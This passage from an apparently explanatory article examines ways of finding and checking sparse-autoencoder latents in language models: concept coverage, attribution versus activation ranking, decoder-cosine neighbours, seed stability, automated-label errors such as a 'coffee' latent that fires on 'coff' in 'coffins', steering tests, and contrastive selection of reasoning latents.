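The researchers found a clearer pattern when they compared coverage with how often a concept's name appears in text. They searched for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not, and larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. For the 34M dictionary, that threshold is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By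 the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

It is harder to tell whether a dictionary includes a particular concept. The forum post compared 22 safety-related latents that the report lists from the 1M dictionary with the report's list from the 34M dictionary. It found similar latents for 7 of them and concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of latents. A commenter replied that the published lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that access to the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing ones. The reply is convincing because a list of selected latents can't establish what a dictionary lacks. The researchers would have to search the larger dictionary for each concept.

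### What a ranking by activation misses

Some latents that matter to the model's answer fire too weakly to appear near the top of a ranking by activation. Templeton and colleagues demonstrated this with the 1M dictionary and an unfinished sentence: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model answers Sacramento, which requires connecting Bryant with Los Angeles and Los Angeles with California, though the sentence mentions neither place.

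To measure each latent's effect, they ablated it, setting its activation to zero and checking how far this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely alternative. The five latents with the largest effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Three of the five ranked very low by activation across the prompt:

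| Latent | Rank by activation |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Lakers | 70th |
| California | 97th |
| Los Angeles | 162nd |

A person reading the labels of the ten most active latents would have found none of these three latents, which represent steps that the model has to infer. The strongest activations often reflect what the text contains, such as particular words. Only 3 of the 10 most active latents were among the 10 with the largest ablation effects. A search using a prompt about the Lakers might easily find the Lakers latent, but someone studying this sentence would first have to guess that it was involved.

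Ablation is slow because it requires a separate run of the model for each active latent at each token. This prompt has about 14 tokens with up to 300 active latents each, so testing them all could take some 4,000 runs. Attribution is a faster approximation. Let Δ be the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Albany". The attribution of latent *i* is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta\right)$$

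Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta$ describes how Δ responds to small changes in the activation vector. The product estimates how much of the preference for "Sacramento" would disappear without the latent. A latent with an activation of 10 whose decoder direction changes Δ by 0.01 per unit has an attribution of 0.1. A second latent with an activation of 1 and a change of 0.5 per unit has an attribution of 0.5, so it ranks higher despite firing a tenth as strongly.

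Of the 10 latents with the highest attribution, 8 were among the 10 with the largest ablation effects. This comparison somewhat favours attribution, which is designed to approximate ablation. The overlap and the correlation of 0.8 between the two measures in the report's case studies show that the approximation worked well here. The poor result for activation is more informative, because it shows that how strongly a latent activates may tell us little about its effect on a particular answer.

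A second prompt tested whether these latents did more than respond to the general subject. When the model had to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects. The California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, which makes sense because the answer no longer depends on the state.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". With other choices of alternative answer, attribution sometimes found latents broadly related to trivia questions or places. For some other prompts, it mainly found latents for the words in the prompt or the answer, with no interesting steps between them. The example shows that activation ranking can miss important latents, but not how often this happens or how often attribution will reveal a chain of reasoning.

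### The random samples in the same report

All the latents above were selected in some way. Templeton and colleagues begin with four, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They chose latents with straightforward interpretations so that automated scoring would be more reliable, and they say the four are "not intended to be a representative example of all features in our SAEs". Two of the four come from the 34M dictionary and two from the 1M dictionary.

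The report also compares random latents with random neurons. In the largest comparison, Claude 3 Opus repeated the 2023 paper's test of labels and predicted activations on 100 latents and 100 neurons. The researchers report that the latents were "significantly more interpretable on average". They also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by eye and found the neurons much harder to interpret, typically because they fired in several unrelated contexts. Random latents also scored higher than random neurons on the 0-to-3 specificity scale.

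They present the automated results as plots, and the text doesn't give an average score or the share of latents above any cut-off. They also don't say how many of the 50 latents they inspected by eye made sense. The one exact figure in this part of the report compares latents with neurons instead. For 82% of a random subset of latents in the 1M dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. That suggests most latents aren't copies of single neurons, but a latent can differ from every neuron and still be impossible to interpret.

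A sample of 100 would have been large enough for a useful estimate. If people had judged each latent clean or not, the margin of error on the clean share would have been at most about ten percentage points. The published comparison supports a weaker claim, that latents are easier to interpret than neurons on average. This could be true if nearly all latents were clean, or if only half were and neurons were much worse.

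It also matters which dictionary the 100 latents came from. If they came from the 1M dictionary, like those in the correlation check, they provide no direct evidence about the 34M dictionary, which contains the bridge latent and has far more dead latents.

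## Neighbours by decoder cosine similarity

Once a searcher has one interesting latent, the dictionary itself can supply more. The searcher compares that latent's decoder direction with every other latent's, sorts the results, and reads the labels and examples of the closest. The comparison uses only the SAE's weights, so nobody has to write new prompts. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

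$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2}$$

It equals 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Cosines between random directions provide a baseline for judging whether a cosine is high. In *D* dimensions, they average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*D*. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the standard deviation would be 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest of a million random cosines is usually almost five standard deviations above the average, so a feature's nearest neighbour among a million random directions would have a cosine of about 0.08. Among 34 million, it would be about 0.09.

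Trained decoder directions are not random, so this is only a rough comparison. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a group of decoder directions in GPT-2 SAEs that effectively filled only about 60% of the available dimensions. The same crowding in 4,096 dimensions would raise the highest cosine similarity between one direction and a million random others to about 0.10.

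A cosine can also be far above chance and still indicate a poor match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. For one latent in the larger dictionary, the nearest latents had a cosine of only about 0.3. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, that is about eight standard deviations above the zero expected by chance. Yet the smaller SAE reconstructed activations considerably worse on inputs where this latent fired, which suggests that it had no equivalent. Many researchers count two latents as a match only if their cosine is at least 0.7.

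### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked at the neighbours of several latents, including the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which they had found with a prompt. Its close neighbours include latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Further away are latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and further still are latents for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. The researchers conclude that latents with closer decoder directions tend to represent more closely related concepts.

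The neighbourhood of an immunology latent has several distinct clusters. One concerns people with weakened immune systems. Latents for particular diseases, immune responses and the organs involved lie on one side of it, and latents for antibodies and techniques such as vaccination lie on the other. A separate cluster concerns immunity in legal and social settings. Reading neighbours can therefore turn up latents, such as those for legal immunity, that someone looking for medical ones might not have thought to search for. The separate cluster also suggests that latents can be close because they share a word or a loose analogy.

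The neighbours of a latent for inner conflict do not separate cleanly into clusters. Latents for balancing trade-offs lie near others for opposing principles and legal conflict, while latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are some distance away. This example is useful because many abstract subjects lack the ready-made categories that places and diseases have. The researchers describe the themes they saw in all three neighbourhoods but do not count the neighbours that had no clear meaning.

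The same comparison works between dictionaries of different sizes. A "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. The 4M and 34M dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents nearby that did not come from splitting, since the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary seem unrelated to earthquakes.

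Feature splitting can make a list of neighbours less varied. If the eleven San Francisco latents were all closer to one another than to anything else, the ten nearest neighbours of any one would be the other ten. A searcher who read ten neighbours in each dictionary would then cover less of the subject in the largest dictionary than in the smaller ones.

### What the starting latent determines

A neighbour search finds latents close to a starting latent that someone has chosen. If the starting latent is clean and its topic is well covered, the search will probably lead to other latents on that topic. Reading 100 neighbours of each of three starting latents would cover 300 of the 12 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary, and the choice of starting latents would determine which 300.

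Suppose a quarter of a dictionary's latents belong to well-covered topics, where 90% are clean, and the rest belong to topics where only 50% are. A random sample would be about 60% clean. If neighbours always come from the same kind of topic, a search that starts from a famous landmark would give a 90% clean sample. Picking the starting point at random from all clean latents would reduce the bias but not remove it. The neighbours would be 65% clean on average, because well-covered topics contain a quarter of all latents but 37.5% of the clean ones.

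A related meaning is also weak evidence that a neighbour is monosemantic, because decoder cosine doesn't measure when a latent fires. A neighbour of the bridge latent could fire strongly on Alcatraz and weakly on recipes and error messages, and a searcher couldn't tell this from its cosine with the bridge latent. They would still have to read examples from the neighbour's whole activation range.

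### Closeness, meaning and activity

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested how well decoder cosine similarity predicts similarity of meaning. They had a language model label each latent from its top-activating examples, then compared the embeddings of the labels. Across 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation between decoder cosine similarity and label similarity was 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the SAEs.

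The relationship is consistent but moderate. It could be stronger than measured, because errors in the labels would weaken the correlation. But the labels reflect only the examples that activate each latent most strongly, so two latents with the same label might still differ at lower activations.

Decoder cosine similarity is a less reliable guide to when latents fire. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of latent pairs with closely aligned decoder directions in the same SAE fired at largely separate positions in text. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired.

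Two latents from a 65,000-latent SAE trained on the small model Pythia-160M have similar effects on the model's output but respond to different contexts. One fires around "the", and the other around possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In the test text, they fired at 316 and 57 positions respectively, and both fired at just 7, or 1.9% of the positions where either fired. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where both latents were off made the word "aim" more likely, and the two effects on the output had a cosine of 0.94.

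By contrast, Leask and colleagues found that decoder cosine similarity and activation similarity were highly correlated at the cosine values that mattered for their comparison. The difference may arise because they compared latents from two separate dictionaries. Within one dictionary, the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicates that fire together, since a single latent could replace both and incur a smaller penalty. The near-duplicates that remain are therefore likely to fire at different times. The penalty does not discourage duplicates across separately trained dictionaries. A neighbour search normally stays within one dictionary, where decoder cosine similarity is probably a poorer guide to activation similarity than it is across dictionaries.

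Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, separate three kinds of similarity that a searcher might have in mind. Decoder similarity compares directions, activation similarity compares when and how strongly latents fire, and causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when each latent's contribution is removed. They define activation similarity as

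$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two latents' activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations always rise and fall in proportion.

Decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. If all activation vectors point in one direction and differ only in length, one latent could fire for lengths up to 2 and another for all greater lengths, both with the same decoder direction. Their decoder cosine would be 1 and their activation similarity 0. Conversely, two latents could always fire together at equal strength but have perpendicular decoder directions, which gives a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

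Latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can have opposite effects on the output. Let **u** and **v** be perpendicular unit vectors, and let two decoder directions be proportional to **u** + 0.1**v** and **u** − 0.1**v**. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the rest of the model responds only to **v**, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. This example shows that opposite effects are possible, but not how often they occur in trained SAEs.

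Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem between adjacent layers of Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked for cases where a latent already active in the residual stream and a latent in the next layer's update jointly predict a target latent. They called an effect strong if removing the update latent changed the target's activation by at least two standard deviations.

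Of 262,735 candidate combinations, 38,125 (14.5%) had strong effects. The share rose to 70% when the update latent's decoder cosine with the target was at least 0.7, so a high cosine was a good sign of a causal link. But in 88% of the strong cases, neither source latent reached 0.7 with the target, and in 62% neither reached 0.4, so a search by cosine would have missed most of the links. In a check of only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates on the larger Gemma-3-4B, neither source latent reached 0.7 in 54% of the strong cases. These results concern links between layers, so the percentages may not apply to neighbours in a single dictionary, but they are a reason not to assume that a latent with a low cosine is unrelated.

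### Training the same SAE twice

A feature's neighbours also depend on the training run that produced the dictionary. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the seed and trained each SAE on the same data in the same order.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, about 30% were shared between two seeds. For 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. The strict definition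 lowers these shares, but most pairs on Pythia were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better automated labels on average, measured by how well a language model could use the labels to tell activating texts from others. But many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. In one mismatched pair with a cosine of 0.27, a latent for definite articles and similar words in legal language scored 0.91, while its assigned partner, labelled as punctuation or short connecting words, scored 0.46. The researchers chose pairs with one high and one low score, so this example shows that a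 run can miss an interpretable latent, but not how often that happens.

The share of latents that match between seeds seems to fall as dictionary size increases. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many latents to fire at once, which Paulo and Belrose found reduces overlap, so size may not explain the whole drop.

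The design of the SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the others, using decoder cosine alone with a threshold of 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also tested other designs:

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
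|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The ReLU design was the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The Sonnet SAEs use ReLU, which should help their stability, but they are far larger than any dictionary in these studies, so it is hard to predict how many of the bridge latent's neighbours would reappear with another seed. If each had a 30% chance, about three in a list of ten would reappear, though neighbours on common topics may well reappear more often.

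*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a constraint tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

When a latent has no match in another SAE, the other SAE may still have captured the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run, even though the individual latents differ. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 concepts with unrestricted directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Latents for the first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide a plane shared by so many concepts in many ways.

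A tight group of neighbouring latents may reflect a real region of the model's activations, while the boundaries between those latents may be partly accidents of training. Repeating the search in an SAE trained from another seed would help show which neighbours are stable, but not whether each one represents a single concept, because a latent that mixes two concepts can also reappear.

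## Coffee latents and keyword search over automated labels

A search over automated labels needs only a word, whereas a neighbour search needs a latent to start from. A label search can also cover every labelled latent in every layer of a model at once, which probably makes it the easiest way for a newcomer to find a latent. However, its results depend on the labels, each of which is a short phrase that a language model wrote after reading a few passages.

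### Writing labels and searching them

A latent's label depends on which passages the labelling model reads. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to write its labels. The prompt contains ten random passages on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ten random passages on which it does not. The labelling model must name the most specific property that the first ten share and the second ten lack. It must also read the words before the marked tokens, because the latent may be responding to those.

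A keyword search returns the labels that contain a given word. A similarity search uses a text embedding model to turn the query and every label into vectors, then ranks the labels by cosine similarity to the query, so a query for "espresso" can find a label about coffee. Both methods compare the query only with the labels and don't check what makes a latent fire.

Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the insides of language models, lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors. They can search by similarity to the label or run their own text through a model and see which latents fire most. Lin (2025), the site's creator, introduced a third method in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, which lists the top latents for each token of a text but covers only one dictionary at a time. Lin also describes how users can have a language model of their choice write new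 labels. Each latent has its own page with its strongest examples, how often it fires, and a box for testing it on new text. The site also has a button that jumps to a random latent.

Text search and label search can fail in different ways. In an example from its documentation, Neuronpedia runs a sentence about Charles Dickens's novel *Great Expectations* through a model and ranks latents by their activity on the title. The top result is a latent that fires on the word "Great". A label search for "Dickens" would avoid this problem, but it could find only latents whose labels mention Dickens or something similar.

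### Five coffee latents in one layer

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. Llama Scope has a separate dictionary of 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers, or about a million in total. The researchers worked in Neuronpedia, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

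They started with a latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which they chose for its clear meaning and normal activation pattern. They also used a keyword search to collect every latent whose label contains "coffee", and found more than 150 across the 32 layers.

The first latent mostly matched its label. It fired on words like "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations, but it did not fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". The researchers also wrote 16 sentences ranging from irrelevant to clearly about coffee, and the latent's average and maximum activations rose with relevance. The test was small, and the researchers wrote the sentences with the label in mind, but the latent would be a reasonable example to showcase.

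Layer 18 has four other latents with "coffee" in their labels. For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases that fit its label. The list for "references to cafes and coffee culture" includes "Barista", "Latte art" and "Coffeehouse playlist". They then measured how strongly every latent fired on every list and rescaled the results so that latents with different activation ranges could be compared. If the labels distinguish the latents, each list should activate its own latent most strongly.

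| Label that the ten terms were meant to suit | Score of that latent | Highest score on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the same latent) |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the same latent) |
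| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

Only two of the five lists gave the expected result. If the labels carried no information and each latent were equally likely to score highest on each list, two or more matches would still occur about 26% of the time. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels are unsuitable for telling these latents apart. That may be slightly too strong for the café latent, which scored 4.18 on its own list, where the next highest latent scored 2.5. In the other match, the top two scores were 2.02 and 1.81.

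The test was also harder on some latents than on others. The latent labelled as wine and coffee fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. A list of bare names such as "Merlot" and "Flat white" could hardly activate it, so its low score shows that the label left out the context the latent needs. Some labels are also nearly synonymous. It would be hard to write ten phrases that fit "coffee and coffee-related experiences" but not "coffee and related terms".

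A latent with a general label can also be very narrow. In layer 27, a latent labelled "words related to coffee" fired on only two of the coffee terms the researchers tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Two other latents in that layer have labels about coffee and culture. Both fired on "arabica" and "robusta", but only one fired on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino", and the labels don't indicate which.

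### The coffin latent

The coffin in the paper's title comes from a latent in layer 29 whose full label is "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues found that it fires on the token "coff", which begins both "coffeeshop" and "coffins" in their test text. The word "coffee" is usually a single token, and the latent did not fire on the coffee terms in a passage about baristas and espresso. A keyword search for "coffee" would therefore return a latent that can fail to fire on that word.

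The latent's effect on the output fits the same explanation. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and it continued with "coffin". When they pushed the latent strongly in the negative direction, the model instead wrote "casket", which also suits a funeral but doesn't begin with "coff".

A labelling model can detect this kind of mixture. A latent in layer 1 has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Perhaps its examples included more coffins, or perhaps the labelling model was more accurate in that case. Either way, the layer 29 label was an avoidable mistake, and someone who saw only the two labels might easily have thought the layer 29 latent was the cleaner one.

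Another latent, at layer 18, is labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it also fires on "morsel" and "morals". When the researchers amplified it, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa. But when they amplified it after "My day starts", the model wrote "morning" repeatedly and never mentioned Morocco. Someone who tried only the geography prompt would probably have thought the label was accurate.

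The label of another latent in layer 18, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is too narrow. The latent fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, which fit the label, but also on the exposure setting of a camera. When the researchers suppressed it, the model stopped using "exposure" in a description of photography and wrote about the "way a picture looks". Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the latent mixes several concepts or the labelling model described it badly. The simplest explanation is that the latent fires on the word "exposure" in any sense, in which case a plainer label would have been more accurate.

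Ronge and colleagues chose these failures as examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative study. They also describe several latents that matched their labels, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases such as "would have". Because the failures were selected, just as showcased successes are, we can't use them to estimate how often a plausible label is wrong.

### Steering with a label as the guide

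Steering a model by changing a latent's strength, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, can reveal an error that isn't apparent from the latent's label. Ronge and colleagues set a steering coefficient for each test. Zero leaves the model unchanged, positive values amplify the latent, and negative values suppress it. With the first coffee latent at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

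They ran the same prompt with the three latents in the model that have exactly the label "references to coffee":

| Layer | Coefficient 5 | Coefficient 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mostly the word "coffee", repeated | Disconnected coffee words |
| 19 | A fluent answer about coffee | A fluent answer about coffee |
| 29 (the "coff" latent) | A margarita | A fluent answer about coffee |

Some of these differences may come from the layers rather than the latents. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers tended to have little influence. The labels don't include this information, so someone choosing among the three latents in a list of search results would have little basis for the choice. The layer 29 latent also shows that a successful steering test doesn't confirm that a label describes when a latent fires, since amplifying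 this latent eventually produced text about coffee.

Steering the five layer 18 latents supports some of their labels better than the test with lists of terms did. At high coefficients, the café latent made the model write about reading and working on a laptop in a local café, and the wine-and-coffee latent made it write about a glass of wine. Steering the latent labelled "references to coffee and its cultural significance" at a coefficient of 10 made the model describe a drink as a dark roast and then begin to discuss its tea leaves. At 30, the output was mostly fragments of tea-trade vocabulary, including "estate", "orthodox" (a method of processing tea) and "leaf grade". This latent may have more to do with the tea trade than with coffee culture, which would help explain why it responded weakly to most of the coffee terms. However, steering at such high coefficients is weak evidence of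 how the latent behaves in ordinary text, and its activating examples would be a better guide.

Steering also had less predictable effects. A latent for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at slightly higher settings. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths tested.

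These are single continuations of 70 tokens, generated with a fixed random seed, so some of the surprising results may be due to chance. Slight steering can change the continuation in ways that have little to do with the latent. In a test with a breakfast prompt, suppressing the tea-like latent at −1 removed coffee from the meal, but suppressing it at −2 did not. Separating the latent's effect from this variation would require many continuations per setting.

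### Errors that a search over labels can't reveal

Several of these mistakes follow from how labels are made. Suppose nine out of ten passages that activate a latent are about coffee and the tenth is about coffins. If the labelling model is given ten random activating passages, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none mentions a coffin. If it is given only the strongest examples, there may be no coffin passages among them. The label would then describe the sampled passages accurately but miss that the latent also activates on coffins.

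Labels can also reflect accidental properties of the text collection. In Ronge and colleagues' list, 11 labels mention cancer, usually in connection with the risks of drinking coffee. These latents are spread over ten layers. The labels alone don't show whether a narrow latent for coffee and cancer recurs from layer to layer, or whether a few articles about medical studies supplied the examples for latents that respond to coffee more broadly.

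A label also doesn't show how often a latent fires. In layer 15, a latent labelled as mentions of climate change is active on more than 96% of all tokens. In layer 20, a latent labelled as monetary values reaches its maximum activation only on the special marker that opens every text. Someone searching for climate policy or finance could pick either from a list without noticing the problem. Neuronpedia shows firing frequency on each latent's page, and its search by token can hide very frequent latents and activity on the opening marker, so a searcher who looks beyond the label can easily catch these errors.

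Latents that match the concept but lack a matching label are harder to catch, because they don't appear in the search results. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite chatbot answers in different tones and looked for the latents that became more common. For an "organized" tone, the latent with the largest increase was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which a label search for "organized" would probably have missed. The list of more than 150 coffee latents is also based on labels, so it includes the "coff" latent and leaves out any coffee latent whose label mentions only hot drinks.

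Some latents have no label. The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, which the company Goodfire trained on the larger model Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 latents but only 61,521 available labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this 6% gap may exist because Goodfire removed many latents related to harmful content. If so, a label search for a harmful concept could return nothing even though the SAE had learned a latent for it.

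### Searching documents with thousands of labels

Imperfect labels can still be useful when a search combines many of them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by using latents to find texts with a given property, such as a story with an amnesiac character or an answer that shows empathy. Their method first finds latents whose labels resemble the query. A language model then discards the irrelevant latents and ranks the rest, and the method scores each text by a weighted sum of the remaining latents' activations.

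The evaluation used 30 to 50 queries on each of six collections of 10,000 texts, and a language model judged which texts were relevant. Rankings were scored by mean average precision. The average precision for one query is found by taking the share of relevant texts up to and including each relevant text in the ranking, then averaging those shares. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all queries. The strongest baseline had a language model write example phrases for each query and then searched for texts with similar embeddings.

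| Collection | Search through SAE labels | Embedding search with example phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 |
| Chat responses | 0.418 | 0.373 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 |
| The Pile | 0.443 | 0.446 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 |

The SAE method did clearly better on three collections, clearly worse on one, and nearly tied on the other two. It was especially good at finding texts that have a property without mentioning it. For the query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embedding search returned a text that discussed such problems, while the SAE method returned a text that kept repeating the same French phrase. It could do this because it used latents with labels such as "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop".

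This is good evidence that the labels contain useful information, but weak evidence about whether an individual latent matches its label. When Jiang and colleagues changed the weighting to rely almost entirely on the top-ranked latents, performance was poor. They attribute this to labels that are "fine-grained and imprecise". Adding up many latents helps because a false alarm from one has less effect on the total. A person who searches for a label and picks the best result doesn't get this benefit, because they rely on a single latent.

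### What better labels can fix

The problem in the coffee study may lie in the labels rather than the latents. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 most important latents before using them to compare texts, to "mitigate bad latent labels". They also relabelled the whole dictionary with passages from the Pile and from a large set of chatbot conversations, and retrieval improved on collections similar to those passages. They plot the gain but don't state its size in the text, so it is hard to say how much of the problem relabelling solves. The gain also depended on the type of text, which suggests that a label describes a latent's behaviour in one collection and may fit less well in others.

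Their method of drawing random activating passages should help with latents like the "coff" one, as long as the second meaning is common enough to turn up. The random non-activating passages probably help less than one might expect. To correct a label as broad as "words related to coffee", the labelling model needs passages about coffee on which the latent stays off. If one passage in a thousand mentions coffee, ten random ones have about a 1% chance of including any. Choosing passages close to the label's meaning would test it much better.

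If a latent responds to unrelated things, changing its label from "coffee" to "coffee and coffins" makes the label more accurate but doesn't make the latent more monosemantic. The better label would at least let a searcher see the problem and choose another latent.

A searcher can also test a promising latent on new text before trusting its label. Lin entered a few words beginning with "z" and found a latent that seemed to fire on such words. He had first raised the limit on how often a latent may fire, because a general latent for "z" words should be active in more texts than one for "zebra". He then tried 427 words from a Scrabble list, and the latent fired on every one. The list contained only words beginning with "z", so the test shows excellent sensitivity but not whether the latent fires only on such words. Adding a few hundred words beginning with other letters would have tested that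 too.

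## Reasoning latents selected by contrast

Contrastive selection ranks latents by how differently they activate on texts with and without a property, then keeps the highest-ranked. It needs neither a label nor one well-chosen prompt. Templeton and colleagues' negative prompts did something similar with a few texts. Using more texts averages out the quirks of single prompts, but it doesn't remove other consistent differences between the two sets of texts.

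Reasoning is a popular target because many language models now write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire selectively on words associated with reasoning. They report that amplifying these latents raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and lengthened the model's reasoning by 20.5%. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared two small Pythia models on maths problems with and without chain-of-thought prompts, and they describe the latents they extracted as monosemantic.

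In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the inference behind such claims, that a latent represents reasoning if it fires more on reasoning text. They selected their own candidate latents instead of retesting those named in earlier papers, although one of their SAEs came from Galichin and colleagues.

### How a word can outrank reasoning

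For each text, Ma and colleagues recorded a latent's highest activation on any token. They then scored latent *i* with Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R} - \bar{a}_i^{N}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{R}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{N}$ are the latent's average scores on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and $s_i$ is the pooled within-group standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

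Suppose there are 1,000 chain-of-thought excerpts and 1,000 web passages. Some excerpts only restate a question, and some web passages contain arguments. Two latents fire at strength 10, one on the word "therefore" and the other on every text that contains reasoning and on nothing else.

| Invented latent | Fires on chain-of-thought excerpts | Fires on web passages | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "therefore" | 60% | 5% | 1.45 |
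| Actual reasoning | 80% | 30% | 1.16 |

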